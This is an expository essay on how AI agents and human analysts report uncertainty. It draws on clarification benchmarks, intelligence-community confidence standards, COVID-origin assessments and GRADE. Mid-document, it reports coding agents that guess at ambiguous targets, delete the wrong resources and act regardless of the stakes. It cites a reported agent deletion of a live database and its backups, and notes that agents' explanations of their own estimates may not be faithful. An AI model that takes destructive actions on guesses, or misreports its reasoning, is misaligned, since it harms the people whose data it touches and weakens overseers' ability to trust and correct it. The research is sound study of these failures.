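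They cite experiments in which separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were nearly interchangeable, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. This is a good reason to drop the pair, but it is also awkward for their own side, because four labels in place of two may be just as hard to estimate separately.

### Doubts that have no probability

Some doubts may not suit a number. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue this for medicine, teaching and law in *Beyond Quantification*. They accept a number for some doubts, such as a 70% chance of bacterial infection. Their example of a doubt that doesn't suit one is a patient who visits often with vague, shifting complaints that might point to domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide whether to ask directly and what to put in the notes, and either could put the patient in danger. More data wouldn't settle this, because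 competent doctors can read the same situation differently and the profession's standards are still changing. Delacroix and colleagues call this *hermeneutic* uncertainty, which comes from a situation being open to interpretation rather than from a gap in knowledge.

They would have the system suggest that the doctor give the patient more time to explain, instead of giving a score. For a teacher marking an essay on religious themes, they propose an indicator that separates comments on writing technique from comments that depend on a contested cultural interpretation. They want each profession to develop such wording collectively and keep revising it, and they admit that this does not suit organisations that buy AI to save time.

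The way probabilities are graded partly explains why Delacroix and colleagues are right. The Brier score needs an outcome that eventually becomes 1 or 0, and "it was appropriate to write this down" never does, so nobody could find out whether a system's 70% for it was calibrated. But the example also contains questions that do have outcomes, such as whether someone is abusing the patient and whether that person can get at the medical record. A doctor would want probabilities for those, and a tactful suggestion to listen longer could conceal how worried the system has reason to be. They also fear that relying on scores will dull professionals' perception, but they offer no experiment to show this. Their argument does add a source of doubt to the list. Some doubts are matters of judgment that no question, search or recheck will settle, and the overseer needs to know that the decision is theirs.

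### Asking, looking up or abstaining instead

An agent that knows a fact is missing could ask the other team itself. Kirchhof and colleagues also say the agent should ask first, then look things up, and only then report any remaining doubt. In the worked case, an agent that ran the right check at the same cost would earn the full 5, and the engineer would receive a proposal with no doubt left to explain. But the agent still has to identify the source of the doubt correctly to pick the right check, so a mislabelled doubt leads to the same wasted effort as before.

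The order matters most on long jobs. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took underspecified tasks from the *LHAW* benchmark (2026) and supplied the missing information at fixed points in the agent's work. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time. The rate was 78% when they learned it a tenth of the way through and 50% when they learned it at three tenths. By seven tenths, learning the goal no longer helped. Information about which inputs to use kept some value until about halfway. A structured report delivered with the finished work therefore comes too late to help with an unclear goal, except as advice to start again. In the same study, three models were free to ask at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average around the middle of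 the job, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

#### Gaps an agent runs into

Newer models are much better at asking, but they still solve far fewer tasks when they have to work out what to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database-query tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential details in each. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about those details. With every detail supplied, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database queries within three tries. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

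Those results are already out of date. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four at finishing tasks, scores 38.3. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3.

Training has probably contributed to the improvement, since several groups have shown that it works. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. It instead trained models with a reward for how much the user's reply to each question raised the probability of the correct answer, and a separate reward for asking when the request was ambiguous. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about underspecified software tasks. The model matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of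 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

#### Gaps that leave no trace

In HiL-Bench, the agent usually discovers a gap by getting stuck on it. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks without access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder situation, in which the records look complete but are wrong. In one of its 43 planning tasks, an agent schedules rides for two vehicles. The records give the first vehicle until 11:40 to return, but the human operator knows that it must be back by 10:00 today.

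Tang and colleagues used an optimisation program to calculate how much each hidden fact mattered. Their measure was the loss that even the safest plan risks when the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds. If one plan is best either way, this loss is zero and the fact isn't worth asking about. They then paired facts that mattered with "twins" that sound equally important but change nothing, such as a 10:40 deadline for the second vehicle.

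The first plans from the four models tested were unworkable on 5% to 28% of tasks when the models received all the facts, and on 58% to 98% when they had to ask for them. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they could barely tell the two apart. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On a group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. The test is harsher than most workplaces in one respect, because the operator ignored general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a helpful colleague would answer.

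Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found a similar weakness across 20,160 runs of 48 computer tasks, with five models and four *harnesses* (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands). They compared complete instructions with versions that left something out:

| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
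| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

The last row should worry an overseer, because the agents finished as often as ever and nothing looked wrong. The success rate of zero is partly due to the design, which holds agents to rules they never saw, but an engineer who forgot to mention that the backups are off limits would judge the agent in the same way. Across all the incomplete and ambiguous versions, agents asked for clarification in 9% to 11% of runs on three harnesses and 27% on the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimated that if someone had answered every question the agents asked, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% with a missing goal, but only from zero to 3.2% with missing constraints.

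An agent that doesn't suspect there is a new deadline can neither ask about it nor list it in a report. For this kind of gap, the fact that agents are bad at asking about missing information is therefore not a reason to have them report it. A structured report with nothing under "missing information" might even reassure an overseer who would otherwise have looked.

#### Gaps an agent guesses its way past

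Reporting can help more when the agent can see the ambiguity and acts anyway. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied jobs similar to the database deletion, such as removing old branches of code or rolling back a release. They ran five combinations of agent software and model, using smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, without a human approval step. When the instruction named its target exactly, the agent affected something it shouldn't have in 9.6% of the runs in which it acted. When the instruction used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several candidates, the figure was 75.1%. The logs showed agents inferring a plausible target from the surroundings and going ahead.

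The stakes also made little difference to how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would damage shared or live systems. This is a serious failing because, by the engineer's formula, a larger possible loss should raise the confidence needed to act. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which an agent working on a test system for the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups.

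How often agents asked questions depended on the software as well as the model. The same small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program and 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, another program. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option. If they are right, developers could get existing models to ask more questions with fairly little effort, at least when the agent can already see the candidates.

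#### Looking things up

Searching for a missing fact saves everyone time if the agent finds it. In the AM-Bench results, agents with unclear or missing context used about 67,000 more tokens than those with complete instructions, the largest increase for any kind of gap, and still succeeded far less often. Huang and colleagues think that much of the increase came from finding and comparing possible sources. Searching doesn't help when several sources look equally good and only the requester knows which one to use, so the agent needs to recognise when to stop searching and ask.

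#### Abstaining

A model can also decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) is a standard test of this. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses the test and lists six reasons why a question in it may have no proper answer. The question may leave out information needed to answer it, have several readings, rest on a false premise or be a matter of opinion. It may also have an answer that nobody knows, or one that has changed since the model was trained. But the test sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, and the model in that paper has one response for all six cases, "I don't know".

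A bare "I don't know" thus has the same weakness as a bare 70%, because it doesn't help the user choose between supplying the omitted detail, looking up today's figure and giving up. Abstaining can also be wasteful, since refusing the deletion is worth 0 to the engineer and the right check is worth 4 or 6. Models also haven't reliably abstained when they had grounds to. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the reasoning models of the time had an internal grasp of whether a problem could be solved but often failed to decline the unsolvable ones.

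### When the overseer still needs a report

Even an agent that always asked the right question would sometimes get no answer. The requester may have left the company or, as Kirchhof and colleagues note, may not know the missing detail either. The agent then has to stop or proceed on an assumption, and if it proceeds, the engineer should see what it assumed.

Other doubts are impossible for the agent to resolve by itself. If it is unfamiliar with a kind of database, asking questions or searching won't change that, so it should hand the job over and give that as the reason. It also can't expose a mistake that it makes on every run, so somebody else has to know that an independent recheck is needed. Matters of judgment, like the doctor's, are for the overseer to decide in any case.

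Overseers also have to divide limited attention between reports and questions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. Even experienced users let more than 90% of its steps pass without intervening. Ji and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. An engineer in that habit would probably approve the deletion at 70% too, although the payoffs favour refusing. If the request names the two matching tables and asks which one to delete, the engineer can't answer it with a reflexive "yes".

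## The two-part report: what intelligence analysis has learned

An agent can report a probability and add a short statement about its basis, without giving a full account of its doubts. For example, it could report that the deletion is 70% likely to be right and add "low confidence, because I have seen no query log for this table". This second part expresses *analytic confidence*, which is how much an analyst trusts the basis of a judgment, as distinct from how likely the event is. American intelligence agencies have written reports of this kind for decades, and the problems this caused them are well documented.

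### From Kent's odds to the Iraq estimate

The agencies had difficulty expressing probability long before they tried to standardise confidence. In 1951 the CIA's estimators called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior estimators, had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ran from 20% to 80%. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites the case from Kent's 1964 essay "Words of Estimative Probability" to show how ambiguous phrases mislead leaders. Kent wanted a short list of phrases, each with its own numerical range.

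The essay didn't discuss confidence. A study by the National Intelligence University, which teaches the agencies' staff, traced the later history using information up to April 2019. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI (2024), released it five years later. In the 1950s, confidence mostly meant a margin of error on an estimated quantity, such as Soviet economic production. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried a true two-part report, giving a percentage for the chance that a judgment was valid and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material. It soon dropped the scheme. For the next quarter century, the agencies occasionally mentioned confidence without saying what they meant by it.

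The problem became clear with the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the 2003 invasion. It expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes and expanding some of them. As Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), this could have meant that the claim was about 90% likely to be true, or that it was about 60% likely and most analysts agreed on that figure. The two readings make very different cases for war, but hardly anyone at the time asked which was right. Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, thought the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were in their conclusion, rather than reaching the wrong one.

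In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly express "uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, required analysts to state a level of confidence and explain it, but didn't define the levels. By 2013 senior readers had complained so much that Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts writing the President's daily briefing to put probability and confidence in separate statements. The revised directive of 2015 extended this requirement to all the agencies.

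### What Directive 203 requires

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current Directive 203, gives analysts two sets of seven terms for likelihood:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
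| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive treats confidence more loosely, with no scale and no criteria for "high", "moderate" or "low". Analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of their sources, and on how well they understand the topic. If they state a confidence level, they must not put it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood.

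Two further requirements come closer to a structured report. Analysts should name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old or scarce information, gaps in knowledge or the nature of the issue, and explain how far the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should also list *indicators*, meaning observations that would make the judgment more or less certain. An agent that followed these rules might write:

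> The deletion is likely to be right (55–80%). Confidence in this judgment is low, because no query log was available. The judgment assumes that a table nobody has written to since March is no longer used. A query from another team in the past month would overturn it.

The last two sentences are the most useful to the engineer, who now knows which assumption to check and what to look for. The first is the least useful. The agent's original 70% was better than "likely", which covers both sides of the 75% threshold and so means approving could be worth anything from −8 to +2.

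ODNI has amended the directive twice since 2015, but neither amendment changed the rules on likelihood and confidence. One, which cites an August 2022 memo, strengthened the office that hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure. The other requires annual training in the standards, and U.S. Congress (2025) also legislated on this training in December 2025.

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage of them used the seven bands. The article proposes four broader bands, partly because analysts waste time debating whether something is likely or very likely. Broader bands would be easier to apply, but they would make it even harder for the engineer to tell which side of a threshold the judgment falls on.

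Even trained reviewers find the standards hard to apply consistently. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a journal editorial, summarises an experiment in which Marcoci and colleagues asked raters to grade intelligence products against the standards. Reliable grades required a group of at least three raters, whereas a probability can be scored without a panel.

### What went wrong with confidence levels

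The university's study concluded that the agencies had generally failed to use confidence levels for their intended purpose. Most agencies agreed on three levels, and all of them gave the most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number and kind of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk that an adversary was deceiving them. "Moderate confidence" could therefore mean different things at different agencies.

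Analysts also appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most products, so the label gave readers almost no information. Assessments that put likelihood and confidence in one sentence confused senior readers. Separating the two didn't end the argument, and the agencies were still issuing new guidance notes in December 2018. Years earlier, one analyst had suggested that the agencies were trying to use one scale for ideas that needed at least two.

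The study's more serious objection is that the two measures depend on the same things. Good sources, sound logic and few gaps justify high confidence, and they also justify a probability far from 50%. Suppose the agent would give the deletion a 90% chance of being right if it fully trusted the database's documentation. It doesn't, so it reports 80% with low confidence. An engineer who sees "low confidence" and lowers the figure to 72% has discounted twice for the same poor documentation, and will refuse a proposal that is worth +2 on average. If the agent had not allowed for the documentation, the engineer would be right to lower the figure. The report therefore has to make clear whether the probability already includes that discount.

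The study illustrates how closely the measures are tied with two statements about a war between the fictional countries Sylvania and Freedonia. According to the study, an analyst could say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade tomorrow, but it would be nonsensical to say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade.

But the CIA once told a president something very like the second statement. In 2007 its director, Michael Hayden, briefed George W. Bush on a building at al-Kibar in Syria that looked like a nuclear reactor. Hayden was personally sure that it was part of a weapons programme, but analysts had found no other parts of such a programme, so he presented the judgment with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat and low confidence made a strike hard to justify. Friedman and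 Zeckhauser treat this as a case in which probability was high but confidence was low. Someone can be nearly certain because of general background knowledge while having little evidence about the particular case, as when a doctor tells a patient, without running any tests, that a rare disease is very unlikely.

The example shows that a two-part report can make sense, but a reader could still count the same weakness twice. If Hayden's near-certainty already allowed for the missing evidence, the low confidence concerned what a government can defend in public and was no reason to think the building harmless. An engineer may also need to know whether a decision can be defended, since "the table looked like others we have deleted" is a poor explanation for a team whose data is gone, even if the guess was a good bet.

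The study set out four options and asked its readers to choose:

- *Reinforce* the existing levels with clear definitions that all agencies share, after a trial that is allowed to fail.
- *Refine* them by rebuilding the idea itself, which the agencies borrowed from statistics without the formulas that gave it meaning there.
- *Replace* them with some other way of conveying uncertainty.
- *Do nothing*.

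Reinforcing makes sense only if the idea is sound and the guidance is at fault, and the study raised doubts about the idea. Refining looks better, because clearer wording would not remove the overlap between the two measures. But in April 2026 ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed Directive 203 among the rules in force, with its passage on confidence unchanged.

### Three things that "confidence" can mean

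Friedman and Zeckhauser offer the most developed version of refining. They divide confidence into three parts and define them using *second-order uncertainty*, an analyst's uncertainty about what the right probability is. The database agent had this kind of uncertainty. It could not tell whether it was working on a kind of database where 90% of its proposals are right or a kind where 50% are, so it averaged the two and got 70%.

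*Reliability of available evidence* is how far the judgment rests on facts about this case rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions. In principle, one could measure it by comparing the analyst's present spread of belief with the spread they would have if they had started with no assumptions. *Range of reasonable opinion* is the width of the present spread, which in the agent's case runs from 50% to 90%. *Responsiveness to new information* is how much the probability might move with further study, which depends on both the evidence and what study the decision-maker is able to do.

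Responsiveness matters most to the engineer's payoff. If a quick test will show which kind of database it is, the agent's estimate will move from 70% to either 90% or 50%, with equal probability. The engineer would approve at 90%, for +6, and refuse at 50%, for 0. Waiting for the test is therefore worth 3 on average, before subtracting any loss from waiting, while deciding now is worth 0. If no such test exists, the range of opinion is still 50% to 90%, but waiting is worth nothing. The agent would report "70%, low confidence" whether or not the test exists.

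Two decisions by American presidents show the difference. In autumn 2010 Barack Obama learned that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and asked for more intelligence. By spring 2011 the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and each week of delay raised the risk that the occupants would leave. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, and Morell put it at 60%. Obama ordered the raid. The analysts studying al-Kibar were more certain, agreed more closely and had better evidence, but the reactor was years away from producing weapons material, so Bush could wait and might learn more.

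#### Whether professionals respond to the difference

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people use these distinctions by surveying 223 national security professionals at the National War College in August 2016. Each read three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, and a restriction on air travel in response to a reported plot. In the rescue scenario, analysts gave either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in a particular compound. Respondents also learned whether the analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their assessment. Friedman and Zeckhauser randomly varied all of these. Respondents then used a seven-point scale to rate whether to approve the action, whether to gather more information first, and whether the action would be ethically problematic or hard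 to defend in public.

All three parts of confidence affected the answers, beyond the effect of the probability. On whether to approve the action, the effect of reliability of evidence narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), while the effects of the other two parts and the probability were significant. Responsiveness should matter for the question about gathering more information, and its effect there was at least twice as large as on any other question.

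The average support for gathering more information, out of seven, shows how two of the parts combined:

| | Further study could change the judgment | Further study is unlikely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement among the analysts made no clear difference when further study could help, but when it couldn't, respondents were still inclined to wait if the analysts disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser see this as a sensible two-step rule. It is harder to defend by the engineer's arithmetic, in which waiting is worthwhile only if something might change. Perhaps the respondents hoped the analysts would settle their differences by talking, or did not want to act against a dissenting expert.

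A second survey asked 1,000 ordinary Americans, recruited online, to make ten political forecasts each, such as the chance that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. They also rated how much reliable information they had, how far reasonable people could differ and how much further study might change their answer. People seemed to treat these as separate questions. They gave all three the same rating on a five-point scale only 17% of the time, and in 25% of cases the ratings differed by at least three points. The correlations between the ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.53.

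The differences also followed a pattern from question to question. Respondents thought they had unusually good information about Clinton's chances and that further study was unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree. So untrained people can give separate ratings, and do so consistently. The survey did not test whether the ratings were right, for instance by giving people more information and seeing whose forecasts moved. The War College survey likewise had no correct answers, so it shows that professionals respond to the three parts, but not that they decide better with them.

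Those professionals also had an advantage over most readers of intelligence reports, because each part came in plain words. Friedman and Zeckhauser knew of no real case in which national security officials had discussed all three together.

### How readers understand the terms

Readers often misunderstand the standard terms when they see them without the numerical ranges. In 2019 Wintle and colleagues showed people statements that used Directive 203's likelihood terms and asked what probabilities the statements conveyed. Without a key, the average match with the official ranges was 32%. Printing the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised it to 66%. Because this scoring could be considered too strict, Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data with a more lenient measure in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021). The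 results still supported the conclusion that the scheme does not produce the shared understanding that national security requires.

Adding a confidence level makes misreading worse. It is meant to indicate how wide a range readers should put around the stated probability. In experiments with intelligence analysts and members of the public, Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that both groups confused confidence with probability. The confidence term changed their estimate of the probability more than the width of the range. The overlap between the two measures encourages this double deduction. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, likewise warns that decision-makers may misread how the two are related.

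Analysts are partly responsible for the confusion. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites work by Friedman and Zeckhauser in which American analysts used words like "probably" to show how confident they were in a conclusion. A study by Barnes found Canadian analysts reluctant to give numbers, partly because they thought a number was hard to calculate when the uncertainty came from lack of knowledge. For an analyst who uses "probably" this way, the word already expresses both the likelihood and the state of the evidence, so a separate confidence level partly repeats it.

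A clear statement of confidence also does not correct a bad probability. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examined about 2,000 national security officials and found that they were overconfident. An official who says 90% when the evidence supports 65% needs practice with feedback, or a correction like the isotonic regression that engineers apply to models.

### The origin of COVID-19

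The agencies' judgments on where COVID-19 came from show the strengths and weaknesses of the two-part report. ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (August 2021) gave the views of the agencies and of the National Intelligence Council, which writes their joint estimates. The council and four agencies thought, with low confidence, that the first human infection most likely came from an animal. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. Three other agencies could not choose between these explanations without more information.

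The assessment several times breaks the directive's rule that confidence and probability belong in separate sentences. Most agencies, for example, "assess with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered". The same sentence appears in ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, a two-page version for the public, the readers least likely to know the difference between the two terms.

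The likelihoods are also vague. "Most likely" isn't one of the directive's seven terms, and with only two serious explanations it may mean a probability of 51% or of 90%. A reader can't tell from "low confidence" and "most likely" whether the council's preference was slight or strong. Nor can the reader tell whether the gap between the council's probability and the dissenting agency's was larger than the gap between that agency's probability and 50%.

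The explanation for the low confidence also shows this overlap. Most agencies could not go above low confidence because the available information didn't distinguish between the hypotheses and there were plausible arguments for the other side. The first reason concerns the basis of the judgment, but the second is mainly a reason to put the probability closer to 50%. Without a number, nobody can tell whether the analysts had already allowed for it.

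The rest of the document is much better and needs neither scale. It lists what is missing, including clinical samples and a full picture of the earliest cases. It gives two reasons the analysts were not more certain that nobody had engineered the virus: some engineering techniques leave no trace, and scientists know too little about natural coronaviruses. It attributes most of the disagreement to how the agencies weigh intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. It also says that a more definite answer could come from learning the specific route by which an animal infected a person, or from proof that a Wuhan laboratory was handling the virus or a close ancestor of it before the outbreak. An annex lists questions whose answers would help.

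A reader can use that list to judge later developments. According to ProPublica, the Department of Energy moved from undecided to favoring a laboratory origin in 2023, with low confidence and in response to new intelligence, while the FBI held the same view with moderate confidence. In January 2025 the CIA also favored a laboratory origin, with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA had no new intelligence and was judging the evidence as a whole. The Department of Energy and the CIA thus reached the same conclusion with the same confidence label, but only the Department was responding to new evidence. An overseer would want to know this in order to decide whether to examine new evidence or question a new weighing of the old.

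In June 2026 ODNI released more records. *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes one of them, a 2020 report which argued that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the capabilities and research activities needed for a release of the virus. Capability is not on the list of deciding facts, so a reader who has the list can see that the report may make a laboratory origin somewhat more plausible without settling the matter.

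Unlike the label, the three-part division shows that the judgment was in practice not very responsive to further work. ODNI expected that a conclusive answer would need China's cooperation, which China was refusing. The poor evidence and the disagreement among experts both suggested waiting for more information, but a government that put off decisions about laboratory safety until the agencies were confident might have waited indefinitely.

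### Climate science and food safety

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also uses two scales. Its likelihood scale resembles the agencies', though "likely" means at least 66%. Its confidence scale is more explicit, because authors have to rate the evidence and the agreement among experts before combining them into one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". If they report both ratings, the reader can see whether confidence is only moderate because studies are few or because many studies conflict. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that climate forecasts often conflict, since detailed simulations that use different models and data reach quite different results. Medicine's GRADE system also rates the certainty of evidence.

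Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, instead start by listing every source of uncertainty they can identify in an assessment. They then express the combined effect of as many of these as they can in one probability or range, and describe in words any they had to leave out, without giving an overall grade for confidence.

This deals with the double deduction. An agent using the method would report 70% and state that the figure allows for the missing query log and for a possible misreading of the dependencies, but not for the chance that the documentation describes an older version of the database. The engineer then knows not to lower the 70% because of the missing log, but to judge for themselves how much caution the documentation calls for.

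Readers have to do more work with this method, and they differ in how much detail they want. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports a small focus group of people who work with the authority. Some of the technical policy-makers wanted details of each source of uncertainty, including its size and which way it might shift the result. Others preferred to hear only whether the assessment was more likely to overstate or understate the risk. Statements that participants found unclear tended to reduce their trust, while simply worded ones did not. An AI system could meet both preferences with less effort than a panel of scientists, by showing a short version first and the list on request.

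### What carries over to AI reports

Some of the agencies' lessons apply to an AI agent with little change. The agent should give a number, which avoids the misreadings that Wintle and colleagues measured. If it describes the basis for the number, it should do so separately and make clear whether the number already reflects it. As the COVID-19 assessment shows, the assumptions and indicators are more useful than a grade because the overseer can use them to decide what to do next.

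The confidence labels "high", "moderate" and "low" are the part of the report most likely to fail again. A model that learned from human reports may well have picked up the habit of writing "moderate". A developer can easily check for this by counting the labels, and can also define them so that outcomes can test them. The natural choice is to define them by responsiveness. "Low confidence" could mean that a standard check is likely to change the probability a lot, and "high confidence" that the check will barely change it.

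The developer could test the labels by running the check on a random sample of proposals and recording the probability before and after. In the example with two kinds of database, the agent's 70% becomes 90% or 50%. Its expected Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. The improvement of 0.04 is the average squared change in the probability, 0.2². If the probability changes this much for proposals labeled "low" and hardly changes for those labeled "high", the labels are informative. If it changes equally for both, the developer should drop the labels. Intelligence agencies can seldom run such a test, because they can't spend another six months collecting intelligence on a random sample of their questions.

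Confidence statements also serve a different purpose when judgments are repeated. Nobody had made hundreds of judgments like the 2002 Iraq estimate about similar countries and checked the results, so a statement about the quality of the evidence had to substitute for a track record. An agent that proposes deletions every day can have a track record on familiar databases, which is better than any confidence label. The second part of the report matters most on an unfamiliar database, where the agent has no record.

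Other features of intelligence work do not carry over to AI systems. When Obama asked why one official said 95% and another 60%, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods because of recent successes, while his own experience with Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. This explanation was useful because it gave the actual reasons for the difference. An engineer who asks an AI agent why it gave a particular number will get a fluent answer, but that answer may not describe what produced the number.

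Agreement and disagreement are also harder to interpret between runs of an AI model than between intelligence agencies. Agencies have different sources and traditions, so their agreement is some evidence that they are right. Ten runs of one model share their training and can all repeat the same mistake, so an engineer should give more weight to agreement between models from different developers.

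The same caution applies when an AI system advises the analysts. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief suggests giving a language model all the reporting that an analyst has, asking it for a probability and comparing its answer with the analyst's. Using the article's proposed bands, ChatGPT rated a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine "possible", or 30–50%. The article offers the comparison as a way to start a debate, which is reasonable if the two figures differ. If they match, the analyst should not become more confident in the evidence, because both figures come from the same reports and a false report would mislead the model and the analyst together.

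Finally, the directive's causes of uncertainty don't cover everything that can go wrong for the engineer. They include gaps in knowledge, and the directive's reference to logic leaves room for reasoning doubt, but they don't mention ambiguous requests. An analyst who is unsure what an official wants to know can usually ask, whereas an agent may already have picked one of two tables and gone ahead. The causes also lack a direct equivalent of an out-of-distribution input. A human analyst who moves from Syria to Peru knows that the subject has changed and will probably admit it, but an agent may meet a new kind of database and still report 70%.

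## Medical decision support: do clinicians need to know why the system is unsure?

Intelligence agencies ask for "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence without settling what each level requires, but medicine has a scheme with definite rules. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates how far doctors can trust the research on a treatment, and raters must give a reason each time they lower the rating. Doctors have used these structured reports about evidence for years. There is much less evidence on the newer question of whether they also benefit from knowing why an AI system is unsure about a particular patient.

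### How GRADE rates evidence

A GRADE rating is high, moderate, low or very low. As *Core GRADE 4* (2025) sets out, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low. Raters then consider five reasons for lowering it:

- *Risk of bias*: the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results.
- *Inconsistency*: the studies' results differ too much from one another.
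- *Indirectness*: the patients, treatment or outcome in the studies differ from the ones the doctor cares about.
- *Imprecision*: the studies had too few patients to pin down the size of the effect.
- *Publication bias*: studies with unwelcome results probably never appeared.

A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two, as in *High-flow nasal oxygenation during gastrointestinal endoscopy*, a review that applies the scheme. Raters can also raise the rating of non-randomised evidence if the effect is very large.

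Suppose five randomised trials have tested a drug meant to keep heart patients from returning to hospital. Together they suggest that it prevents 30 readmissions per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. Because of the side effects, doctors think the drug is worth taking only if it prevents at least 20. A rater would proceed as follows:

1. The evidence comes from randomised trials, so it starts at high.
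2. In four of the five trials, which supply most of the data, the staff who decided on readmission knew who was taking the drug. This is a serious risk of bias, and the rating falls to moderate.
3. The five results are similar and the patients resemble those the doctors want to treat, so inconsistency and indirectness change nothing.
4. The confidence interval includes 20, so the true benefit may be too small to matter. *Core GRADE 2* (2025) tells raters to mark evidence down for imprecision when the interval crosses this threshold, and the rating falls to low.
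5. Small trials funded by industry would raise a suspicion of publication bias, but public bodies paid for these, so the rating stays at low.

A GRADE rater might report the certainty of evidence as "low, because of risk of bias and imprecision". A funder can use these reasons to plan the next study, since a larger trial with the same risk of bias would fix only the imprecision. Evidence from well-run observational studies could also be rated "low", but the remedy there would be a randomised trial. HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a health-information network's summary of recent GRADE papers, notes that the standard results table gives the reasons as well as the rating.

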